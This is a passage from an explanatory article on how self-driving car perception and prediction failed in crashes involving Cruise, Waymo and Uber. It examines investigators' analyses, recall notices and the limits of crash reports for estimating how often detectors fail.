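Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented contact if it had begun at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. Koopman takes this to mean that there was enough time. But she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, so the software would have had to respond with no delay, and I don't think that is a fair standard.

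His argument about the preceding seconds is better. At 4.8 seconds before contact, the Cruise car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the software only checked whether either would conflict with the car's own path. A camera then recorded the Nissan hitting her while the Cruise car was still about 23 m from where it would hit her. With a full second to react, it could have stopped in about 14 m by braking at a moderate 5 m/s².

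Exponent nevertheless writes that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timeline, though the redacted calculations may support it. Its comparison with human drivers is easier to accept, because they typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so most would probably have hit her too. Exponent also concludes that an alert driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

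### A truck towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo recalled the software on 444 cars in February 2024. It said the software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions.

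The pickup was in plain view and belonged to one of the most common classes, but it was unusual because it wasn't moving in the direction it faced. A prediction module can normally rely on a vehicle moving roughly the way it faces. Suppose a pickup faces the car while a tow truck pulls it away at 10 m/s. A model that relied entirely on heading would predict that the pickup would be 20 m nearer after two seconds, when it would be 20 m farther away. Waymo has not said that its software made this error, and measured velocity should normally prevent one so large.

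The second collision is more informative than the first because it shows that cars running the same software can repeat a mistake. Both Waymo cars met the same strange arrangement and failed in the same way, whereas two human drivers might have made different mistakes, or only one might have made any. A rare shape or pose can therefore cause several crashes in a short time if many cars from one fleet pass it.

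### A child behind an SUV

A detector cannot find a person who is completely hidden from its sensors. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo says that its car detected the child as soon as the child emerged, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

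If that account is right, neither the label nor the shape caused the crash. The remaining question is how fast the car should have been going past a parked SUV outside a school. In January 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation to examine, among other things, whether the car had been driving cautiously enough for the location. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage of an inquiry, and opening one does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

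Judging by Waymo's two speeds, a slightly lower approach speed would probably have prevented the collision. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so with the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. The speeds are rounded, so the true margin could be somewhat larger or smaller. The result also doesn't show that 17 mph was unreasonable, because a child could run out closer to the car and make 15 mph too fast as well.

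### What crash reports leave out

A detailed investigation can establish the order of events and distinguish errors that look the same from outside. In Tempe and San Francisco, the car hit a pedestrian whom its sensors had already detected. Investigators could tell only from the logs that the Tempe car made wrong predictions because its labels for the pedestrian kept changing, while the San Francisco car chose the wrong manoeuvre because it had the pedestrian's position wrong.

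Even good logs don't fully explain the detector's behaviour. The NTSB's table gives Herzberg's labels but no confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether "pedestrian" was a close second or not a candidate at all. It also omits the number of lidar points on her and any labels from the cameras. In the forward camera's video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, slightly too late for the car to brake to a stop. Lidar and radar were therefore probably the only useful sensors for most of the sequence, but this is inferred from the video, not from the camera network's output. The automation report also gives the first label inconsistently, as "vehicle" in its table and "other" in its text.

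The company involved usually supplies the data. Uber gave the NTSB a summary and a playback of the sensor recordings, and tested its own new software. Exponent inspected Cruise's data independently, but used Cruise's viewing tool and explanations from Cruise's employees.

Early accounts are even less reliable. On the night of its crash, Cruise drafted a background statement for reporters which said that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that the staff who drafted it did not yet know about the dragging. Cruise's leaders knew by the next morning, but the company did not correct the public account. In its first meetings with most of the regulators, it relied on a video to show what had happened, played over internet connections that may have failed. Anyone who trusted the first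 reports would have concluded that the car's perception played no role after the collision.

Recall notices tend to describe the result of a failure rather than its cause. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because earlier software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A chain is thin and returns few lidar points, so the detector may have missed some chains. But a car could also have detected a chain and treated it as harmless, and a count of collisions doesn't show which happened.

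The official cause of a crash can also hide a perception failure. Sorted by probable cause, the Tempe crash would fall under operator distraction. Conversely, the Santa Monica collision involved a hidden pedestrian, but by Waymo's account it was not a detection failure.

Crash reports are a poor basis for estimating how often detectors fail, because most failures cause no crash. By March 2018, Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the others, the Uber car hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane from a bicycle lane. The bollard was a familiar object in an unusual shape, but the NTSB does not say whether the software detected it. None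 of these records would have revealed that the software could relabel a pedestrian repeatedly for five seconds.

If a detector persistently mislabelled 1% of pedestrians, and one in 10,000 of those was on a collision course that nobody corrected, the fleet would have one crash for every million pedestrians it met. Halving the error rate would prevent one crash per two million pedestrians. That improvement would take many millions of encounters to show in the crash record, whereas a test on 10,000 labelled pedestrians would show mislabelled cases falling from about 100 to 50.
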